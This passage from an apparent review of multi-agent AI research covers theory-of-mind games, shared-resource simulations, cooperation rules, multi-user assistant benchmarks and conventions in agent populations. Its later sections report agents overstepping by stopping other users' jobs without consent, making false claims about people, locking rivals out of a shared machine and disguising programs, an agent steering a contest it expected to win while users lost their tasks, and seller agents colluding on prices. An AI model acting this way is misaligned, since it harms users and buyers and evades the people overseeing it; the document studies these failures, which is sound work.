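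When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed under the general prompts. A prompt telling them to think about what the other player knew raised most models' success rates to between 10% and 30%. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. At least one player typically chose the word for its own profession, as if its partner could also use that private fact. GPT-5.2 made a similar mistake in Cat and Dog when it assumed its own code was the natural one.

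The models' written reasoning shows both weaknesses that Riemer and colleagues distinguished. Many models misstated or ignored what the partner knew, which is a literal failure. In many other games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose words that didn't match, which is a functional failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the scenarios and classified this reasoning, so people need to check the proportions.

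The expected answers in the last condition are also disputable. *Bicycle* stands out as the odd word, but *stitches* also stands out because it is the only word connected to two of the others. A player who ignored its own profession could reasonably pick *stitches*. Without a human baseline, we can't tell how often sensible people would agree on *bicycle*. The second condition gives stronger evidence because its answer follows more directly from what each player knows.

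### Hints that an eavesdropper can read

Each EAST player makes one choice and never learns what the other player did. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) turns the board game Decrypto into a test in which players must keep adjusting to a teammate and an opponent who know different things.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, such as *star*, *jazz*, *thunder* and *plane*. Each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. For 2-3-4, she might say "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob uses the keywords to guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, so she guesses from the hints given on earlier turns. If an earlier hint for digit 3 was "lightning", she could link "Zeus" to 3 as well. Alice and Bob lose if Bob guesses wrong twice or Eve guesses right twice, and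 they win if they last eight turns. Alice therefore needs hints that Bob can decode with the keywords but Eve can't decode without them.

Two simple programs that choose hints by measuring word similarity did better together than any of the language models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The programs did badly when paired with language models because the partners associated words differently.

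To compare models with people, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games by human pairs and then replaced the human Bob with a model. The people won 40% of their games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking won 17%, DeepSeek-R1 won 7% and GPT-4o won 3%. The comparison favours the people, because the human Alice chose her hints for a human partner and could not adapt them when a model misinterpreted them.

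In the more revealing test, the model playing Alice gave the hints and then predicted Eve's guess. Eve was right about 52% of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would be right on nearly every turn, even the first, when she had no earlier hints and a one in 24 chance of guessing the code. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. The models based their predictions on what Alice knew, as young children do when they say that Sally will look in the box.

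A model that predicted Eve would break the code should have chosen different hints, so its prediction and its action were inconsistent. A test of prediction alone would have missed this. Prediction accuracy would also have been misleading, because a model that always predicts Eve will be right is correct about half the time. Llama 3.1 70B predicted Eve's exact guess less often than the others, but it was the only one to recognise that she could do no more than guess on the first turn. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

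### When to believe the odd one out

An agent also needs to judge whether what others tell it is true. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two experiments on this with Claude models. In the first, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world. One of them lies at a fixed rate, and the agent gets no warning that any source may be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, a lie eventually contradicts what honest scouts say. At higher lying rates, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

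The second experiment uses a hidden profile, a design that psychologists developed to study group decisions. The facts that everyone has favour the wrong option, and each member also holds a fact that nobody else has. Together these private facts show which option is right. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has well-supplied hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that the school on North Hill lacks privacy. But each agent also knows one of these facts:

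- the river is just below the bridge to West City
- a dam upstream is about to release water
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town
- a massive fire is blocking the truck

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. Each fact looks minor on its own, so an agent will see why its fact matters only by sharing it or asking what the others know.

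Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model in which groups of four agents chose between two options. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of cases, and groups of the other Claude models did so in 17–36%. The decisions were easy for a single agent with all the facts, which was right almost every time. If all four agents had voted by tossing coins, the right option would have won at least three votes 31% of the time, so groups of most models did no better than chance.

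Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama models. Groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Human groups also did worse than fully informed individuals in three of the tasks, choosing correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4%. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent much more of their discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member had.

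A group can fail because a member keeps a fact to itself or because the others ignore it. Li and colleagues found that agents could use private facts once someone had stated them. The agents mainly failed to consider that others might know something they had not yet said. Simple rules for structuring the discussion improved results substantially. The two studies' results differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic found that performance rose with general ability, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its individual reasoning reliably predicted a group's success. Anthropic's trend depends heavily on Mythos 5, which is newer than any model Li and colleagues tested.

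Making agents more sceptical would help with the lying scout, since the agent should discount the one report that disagrees with the rest. But it would hurt the hidden-profile groups, where the one member who disagrees may hold the decisive fact. Making agents more trusting would have the opposite effects, so Anthropic argues that no single level of trust can fix both problems.

The cases differ in who was in a position to know. The other scouts saw the same road as the liar, so their reports are evidence against the lie, whereas nobody else in the evacuation group had seen the dam, so their silence about it is no evidence either way. An agent that tracks what each source could have observed can be suspicious in the first case and receptive in the second. Anthropic concludes that its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong,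 but don't tend to act on this unprompted.

### One step deeper than the partner

Reasoning more deeply about a partner does not always help. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a game in which two agents each choose A or B and earn 5 points only if their choices differ. An order-0 agent responds to its partner's last choice. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, and an order-2 agent assumes its partner is order 1. Suppose both agents in the game have just chosen A and earned nothing.

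| Agent | What it expects from its partner | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Another A | B |
| Order 1 | A switch to B | A |
| Order 2 | Another A, because the partner expects it to switch | B |

Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch, so both choose A again. An order-0 agent and an order-2 agent both switch to B. Only agents whose orders differ by one make different choices. In experiments with Llama 3.3 70B, those pairs earned the maximum of 75 points over 15 rounds, and all other pairs earned nothing when they could see only the previous round. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game set in a small kitchen, pairs one order apart finished in 44 to 51 steps on average, while the other pairs took 84 to 100 steps out of a limit of 100.

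Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent works out its partner's order from experience. It simulates three partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and has each predict the real partner's next action. It relies on the one with the fewest mistakes so far and picks the action that fits that prediction. After seeing what the partner did, it updates the three records. With partners of a fixed order, this agent earned 70 or 75 points out of 75, losing at most one round while it learned.

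Two of these adaptive agents earned nothing when they played together. They start alike and see the same results, so they revise their estimates in the same way and keep making the same choice. A second version chooses among the imaginary partners at random, giving more weight to those with better records. The randomness lets two identical agents make different choices, and together they averaged 64 to 68 points.

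The size of the effect depends on the game. When Mu and colleagues made the model's output more random and added a third option, so that two of the three choices would succeed, mismatched pairs earned between 35 and 66 points. The scaffold also gave each agent a fixed order, which an ordinary agent may not have. In Overcooked games with a range of partners, the adaptive agent finished in about 48 or 49 steps, compared with 49 for an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning. So the experiments explain well how deeper reasoning can backfire, but give less reason to expect a large benefit from estimating a partner's order in practice.

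### Does better theory of mind improve results?

If weak theory of mind causes these failures, improving it should make agents better partners. Gong, Chen and colleagues tested this in conversations between AI and people (*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, 2026). They used four methods to improve theory of mind in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two were prompts, one asking the model to take the other person's perspective and one asking it to think ahead about what might happen. The other two trained the model on theory-of-mind problems, though one of these was not tested on GPT-4o because the model could not be trained that way. The methods raised scores on the usual story-based tests.

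None of the methods reliably helped the models do practical work for simulated users, such as mathematics, programming and editing. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 83.2% without the methods and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. In emotional support, GPT-4o's average rating rose slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58 at best. Training worsened Llama's ratings for ethical conduct. When 100 people ranked the models' replies in live conversations, they showed no significant preference for the versions that used the methods.

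These results show that a model can score better on stories without becoming more useful, but they are weaker evidence about theory of mind itself. Solving a math problem with someone may require little insight into their beliefs, and both models were old by 2026. The study also provides no direct evidence about agents working with other agents.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) tested that case and found better results. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict its partner's private reasoning during joint tasks. The partner in training was a copy of the same model, so they could compare each prediction with the partner's actual reasoning. Each prediction consists of ten vectors (lists of numbers) that the model generates before it decides what to do. Training rewarded accurate predictions but not success at the task.

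Training raised the average Overcooked score from 94.7 to 106.7. Just prompting the model to think about its partner gave a score of 96.4, and Mu and colleagues' adaptive method gave 98.9. An agent given its partner's actual intentions and next action scored 117.7, so training captured about half of the gain possible from having that information. The Overcooked gains also appeared when the partner was GPT-5.4, which was not a partner during training. In a negotiation game, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%.

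Gong and colleagues mostly taught models to answer questions about characters in stories, while Sivakumaran and colleagues taught a model to predict its partner and use that prediction in its next decision. Only the second approach clearly helped, possibly because of this difference, although the tasks and models also differed. Even so, the trained model won only 14.8% of its Decrypto games as Bob, up from 10.4%.

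## What happens when the agents serve different interests?

Suppose five people fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and the fish they leave each month double, up to that limit. If each person takes ten tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can keep fishing indefinitely. But each of them earns more this month by taking 15, while the smaller stock that results hurts all five. Economists call this a common-pool resource problem. It is a mixed-motive setting because they all want the fish to last, but each would rather the others took less.

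In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model fish such a lake for up to 12 months. The agents choose their catches privately, code applies all the catches at once, and everyone then sees who took what and can discuss it. If fewer than five tons remain, the stock never recovers. The most the group can take in month *t* without shrinking the stock is

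f(*t*) = max { *x* : *g*(h(*t*) − *x*) ≥ h(*t*) }

where h(*t*) is the stock, *x* is the total catch and *g* is the growth factor. Since *g* is 2, the limit is half the stock. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, while most of the others exhausted the resource within two months. Without discussions, the four best models overused the resource by 22%. The agreements were also fragile. When a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit, the share of GPT-4o runs in which the resource lasted fell from 53% to 33%.

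Either greed or poor arithmetic could explain the collapses. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups survived four months longer on average. They credit universalization, the habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. However, the added sentence also includes the sustainable limit, which would help a model that couldn't calculate it. The arithmetic explanation also fits the strong correlation between a model's accuracy at choosing a sustainable catch in separate test problems and how long its groups survived (R² = 0.92).

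These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses it to study agents that govern themselves.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

A selfish agent may still cooperate if the rules make cooperation serve its own interests. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several such rules in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points.

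In a single round with no added rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In game theory, defecting is the rational choice for an agent with those instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would behave if they chose their own goals.

The added rules change what a selfish agent should do. In the *CoopEval* version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0.

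In the repeated game, the same two players meet again with probability δ after each round. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting at once earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating earns more whenever δ is above one half. The experiments used δ = 0.8, so cooperating earns 10 points on average and defecting at once earns 7.

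With reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see what that partner did before. A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does, so nobody can exploit a player who delegates. A contract moves points between players according to what they do. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

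The scores below are averages over the four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Rule | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32 | not measured |
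| Reputation, with the record of past partners too | 23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, each kind of rule can sustain full cooperation. In practice, reputation helped least, and the experiments don't establish why. The models usually defected against partners who had just defected, as they should under a reputation system. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good record brought little benefit. Mediators and contracts worked best, but someone has to run the mediator and enforce the payments, and agents that meet on the open internet may have no one to do either.

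The averages also don't show which agents benefit. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". An agent can therefore get a high score partly by taking points from a generous partner.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

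Points in a game are a stand-in for what people want from their agents. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen measured results for the users directly, in 77 scenarios where several people's requests compete for one resource. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol and Terra) and Qwen3.8 Max, though not every model in every environment. There are four environments:

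- API budget (25 scenarios): the shared overnight budget for computing jobs described earlier
- merge queue (3 scenarios): four developers want fixes included in a software release, but there is too little testing time for all of them
- clinic (24 scenarios): urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so an agent must move a routine appointment and rebook the patient who loses it
- personal assistant (25 scenarios): 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order or a trip booking, and one of them has a particular request

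The researchers compared three arrangements. A coordinator is one agent that serves every user, much like the solo baseline in the coding studies. In the other two arrangements, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message each other in a talking team but not in a silent team. All the environments except the merge queue make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 talking team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 talking team |
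|---|---|---|---|---|
| API budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Personal assistant | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient stranded. The last row gives how often the final order or booking met the request.

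### The budget that nobody managed

In one API scenario, four researchers' jobs would need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Every job starts automatically, and if no agent steps in, the tokens run out when the jobs are about a third done. Unfinished jobs score nothing, so someone has to stop the less important work early. Monday's launch review depends on Nadia's 40 test runs, while Rosa says her jobs can wait until Friday.

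Silent teams rarely managed this, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Talking helped, but many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents acted at least once. In teams of sixteen, only 10% and 25% did. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished, the factor most strongly associated with their lower scores.

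The coordinator's task was easier in one respect, because it could drop one researcher's jobs for the good of the group, whereas an agent working for that researcher has a reason to resist. Part of the gap may therefore reflect loyalty to a user. But loyalty can't explain agents that never act, because doing nothing usually leaves their own user's jobs unfinished too.

Some agents overstepped by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement or warning. GPT and Qwen agents did this about 4 to 7 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the interference freed tokens for other work. A Claude model judged whether the affected agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

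Adding a leader to the Claude teams improved their results by 13 to 57 percentage points across all team sizes, whether the leader controlled all the jobs or only gave advice. The leader was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. With an instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator. But the leader was told to decide early and put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The comparison shows that clear priorities help, but not whether a led team is better than a coordinator with the same instructions.

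Priorities were also the problem in the merge queue. Coordinators almost always merged fixes in order of value, while talking teams put fewer than half of the pairs of fixes in that order. In the hardest scenario, adding a leader without further guidance lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38% and Sonnet 5's from 55% to 44%. The researchers then gave the leader and the agents the release manager's priority order and had the leader drop the last fix at the start. With this help, teams of either model averaged 97%, above their coordinators, though each scenario had only five runs.

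The agents could also do without a leader, but the two models needed different instructions. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone, and did worse when the owner of the last fix was also told to stand down. Sonnet 5 agents needed both instructions.

### The clinic where silence sometimes helped

Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, calls the clinic to move next week's blood test. More than an hour later, his daughter calls about her inhaler and mentions that an emergency dentist has put Dennis on metronidazole. Together, the two calls mean he needs a test that day. In a talking team, a different agent takes each call.

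In half of the clinic scenarios the facts arrive scattered like this, and in the other half the patient gives them all in one call. Scattering the facts lowered the talking team's score from 85% to 45% for Sonnet 5 and from 93% to 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's team scored about 70% either way.

Silent teams matched or beat talking teams for every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. On the same episodes, Opus 5 scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them, and Qwen3.8 Max scored 80.9% and 76.5%. The silent agents still shared the calendar and the patients' notes. If Dennis's daughter mentioned his tablets to one agent, any other agent could then read about them in his record. The API budget had no such record, which may be why silence was so much more harmful there.

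The talking teams often had the information but failed to use it. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's teams missed a scattered patient, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5's agents usually booked these patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, as they should have. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a substitute, such as a place on the waiting list or advice to go to the emergency department.

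Three instructions fixed most of this: not to send an urgent patient away with a substitute, to act on news about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to book the appointment before ending the call. The score for Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and for Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Both then scored higher than their coordinators, which got 84.3% and 74.2%.

The coordinators never received these instructions, so the result doesn't show that a team is the better arrangement. It does suggest that much of the clinic gap came from agents' reluctance to displace a routine patient, a matter of judgement rather than communication. The scenarios may also have favoured the coordinator, because the researchers screened them to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

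### Requests that arrived too late

Four colleagues have $92 for a shared dinner. Darius, who has celiac disease, has left a note asking the team not to use up the budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, since two plain sides are enough. Following his note would let everyone else eat properly and leave ten cents unspent.

Talking teams honoured requests like this about half as often as coordinators did, and silent teams rarely honoured them. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, another agent had sent the request to the agent that made the purchase, but the message arrived before the purchase in only 47–67%. Agents received messages only at their next turn, so an agent could pay before a request reached it. Teams honoured 56–68% of the requests that arrived in time and 19–36% of those that didn't.

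Agents also undid each other's choices. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as adding a dish the person had declined. A Claude judge flagged a false or unsupported claim about someone in more than half of the runs with Claude teams. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour lowered the scores.

To test fixes, they reran episodes in which Claude teams had failed:

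| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, same episode again | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a leader can pay | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can pay with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each person's items and sign-off by each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row shows how much luck contributes, since many failures disappeared on a second try. A leader made almost no difference here, although leaders had helped a lot with the API budget. A leader can settle priorities, but the problem was that the paying agent hadn't yet seen the request, and a leader can miss a message as easily as any other agent.

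Written house rules seem to have helped less than the software check, though the two tests used different episodes. The rules told agents not to change anyone else's items without asking and not to pay until everyone had ordered. In fresh runs, they raised the share of requests honoured from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Agents still overrode the request at some point in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs. Relic's coding teams also did better when software enforced their rules.

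### Three instructions for one codebase

The users in these scenarios could all accept a compromise. Anthropic tested what happens when no compromise is possible. It asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The agents shared the machine where the program ran, had full control over it, and didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

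Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out, shut down each other's work and disguised their own programs. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the agents never resolved the conflict.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. Runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, mostly ended by force or not at all. Hyrax, a software vendor that wrote about the experiment, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force.

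The 98% includes some runs in which a Mythos agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and made peace, which Anthropic counted as a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force sooner. Many of the truces were what a manager would want, with agents apologising, cleaning up the damage and asking a person to decide.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to build all three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent proposed the contest after noting in its reasoning that Rust would probably win, and it deliberately chose measures that would look neutral. The other two agents lost and gave up the tasks their users had set.

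*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce worked for the agents but failed two of the three users. Those two might have lost anyway, since the program could end up in only one language. The stronger objection is that nobody consulted them, because a user might have chosen Go for a reason that a speed test wouldn't show.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents unusual powers over the machine. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can develop, but the percentages can't be used to estimate how often one would occur at work. The agents were also all Claude models, and agents from different developers might find it harder to reach a truce.

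### Sellers that didn't need to talk

Anthropic also had three to eight agents sell the same product, which they could all buy at the same wholesale price. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit. In this Bertrand pricing game, buyers go to the cheapest seller. A seller that undercuts the rest by a cent can take all the customers, so competition should push the price down towards the wholesale cost.

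Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One began by saying that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the cent by reading the public listings.

Anthropic calls both cases collusion, but the evidence is stronger for the first, where the agents made an explicit agreement. Sellers in fierce competition also charge identical prices, so matching prices alone don't prove collusion. A better test is how far the price stays above the wholesale cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. Copies of one model may also arrive at the same price because they reason alike, just as they often name the same city when trying to match. Buyers would pay the same high price in either case, and a ban on private messages would not protect them.

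### Good for whom?

The sellers who keep prices up and the agents who save the lake in GovSim behave in much the same way, each giving up an immediate gain on the understanding that the others will too. But the GovSim agents benefit from their own restraint, while the sellers benefit at the buyers' expense. Suppose the wholesale price is 10 and a buyer would pay up to 20. If the sellers raise their price from 10 to 18, their gain rises from 0 to 8 and the buyer's falls from 10 to 2. A test that scored the sellers on their joint profit would count this as a large improvement in coordination.

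Tewolde and colleagues similarly warn in *CoopEval* that rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Contracts and repeated interactions, for example, would be as useful to agents fixing prices as to players in a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether coordination did any good therefore depends on whose results are counted, and the people affected may not take part in the simulation at all. They include the buyers in the pricing game and the users whose instructions the agents traded away in the conflict over the codebase. Even a score that includes every user can mislead. In the API budget case, stopping other people's jobs without asking tended to raise the total, so the researchers had to measure consent and the spread of results across users separately to see the harm done.

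Testing agents one at a time won't reveal these problems either. A cartel, for example, needs more than one seller, so testing a single seller can't show whether it would join one. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams in simulated consulting and software firms got more done than single agents but behaved less ethically. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack safety properties that each of its members has.

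## What changes when there are dozens or thousands of agents?

Two agents only need to agree on a code with each other. In a population of hundreds, each agent may deal with only a few others, and a pair that has agreed on one code may next meet partners who use another. A common convention then has to spread from pair to pair, without anyone choosing it for the group.

### How a convention forms without a leader

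Researchers study this process with the naming game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of one model. On each turn, two agents drawn at random each pick one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's memory holds only its last five meetings. The prompt describes a game between two players, so the agents have no information that they belong to a population, and they earn no points for wider agreement across the group.

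At first the agents choose roughly at random and rarely match. They tend to repeat a letter that worked and drop one that failed. If one letter becomes slightly more common by chance, agents who use it succeed slightly more often. They keep using it, so it appears in more agents' memories and eventually replaces the other letters.

Groups of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had each settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 70B groups took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds, though a round contains more meetings in a larger group.

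### Groups with preferences that their members lack

In the experiments, groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even though any letter would have served equally well. The letters they favoured differed between models. Individual agents' preferences explain part of this. For example, when the choices include the letter A, most agents pick it at once and the group always settles on it.

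But groups also developed favourites when their members started with none. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents with empty memories chose M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By an agent's third meeting, the figure was 56%. This happened because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories, a bias that testing it with an empty memory would not reveal. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

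The bias has more effect in larger groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each model was to choose either of two words after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between the words "White" and "African". Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of the simulations, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically every time. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out as groups grow, so the slight bias in how agents respond to their histories decides the outcome in large ones.

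Group size can reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with 24 agents may therefore mislead us about how 1,000 will behave.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a small minority could overturn an established convention. To groups that had all been using one letter, they added agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, about a quarter of the group has been enough to change a convention. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B, and it was larger when the model was already biased toward the established letter. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2% means a single agent. Short memories probably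 made the change easier, since those agents kept a record of only three meetings and soon lost the evidence that the old letter had worked.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. They showed the rules to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and answered that a successful choice should be repeated, and many predicted that everyone would converge. They argue that agents following a known script can't be distinguished from agents developing a convention spontaneously.

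Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that all the models they asked assumed there was only one opponent. An agent that followed the two-player script, repeating its first successful letter forever, would prevent a larger group from agreeing. The script also doesn't explain why groups favour particular letters or why a minority can change the convention. This answers the data-leakage objection well for those two findings. The objection has more force against using such groups as models of human society, because people have rarely read the theory before they form a convention.

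### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

Agents in the naming game see only their own past meetings. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied agents that can see everyone's current choice. Their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the procedure. Half the agents start with the opinion "k" and half with "z". The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it all the other agents' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory, get no reward, and are not told to agree. The letters mean nothing, and the program often swaps them to cancel any preference for one. With "yes" and "no", the models' preference for "yes" was too strong to cancel.

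The rule that describes the agents' choices depends on the size of the majority:

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of agents supporting the first and second options, and *N* is the size of the group. P(*m*) is the probability that an agent picks the first option. Tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The same equation describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet. It fitted all ten language models well except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

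Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and picks that option half the time. An agent with β = 1 picks it 60% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 77% of the time. The first threshold is at β = 1, where an agent's chance of picking the option is about equal to the share of agents who already support it. Below this threshold, the chance is lower than the share, so the group drifts back towards an even split. Above it, the chance is higher than the share, so the majority grows.

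Even a growing majority may stop short of full agreement. When everyone else agrees, an agent still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of *N* agents this produces about *N*e^(−2β) dissenters, which is fewer than one only if

β > ½ log *N*

with log the natural logarithm. This second threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time needed to reach full agreement grows slowly with the size of the group. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never agree.

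For most models, β falls as the group gets larger, while the threshold rises. The size at which the two meet is the largest group that can be expected to agree. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The time measurements for GPT-4 Turbo include only one run with 1,000 agents, so its limit is a rough estimate. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models generally had higher limits, so newer ones may well agree in much larger groups.

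De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 200 social relationships. The comparison is loose, because maintaining a friendship is much harder than reading a list of letters. De Marzo told Öz (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026) that the results show "a basic ingredient" of coordination but don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

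Following the majority did these agents no harm because they had no right answer to find, but in the hidden-profile discussions described earlier, it would lead a group to the wrong option. According to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, the Konstanz researchers found in a follow-up study that groups of agents can agree completely on a wrong decision.

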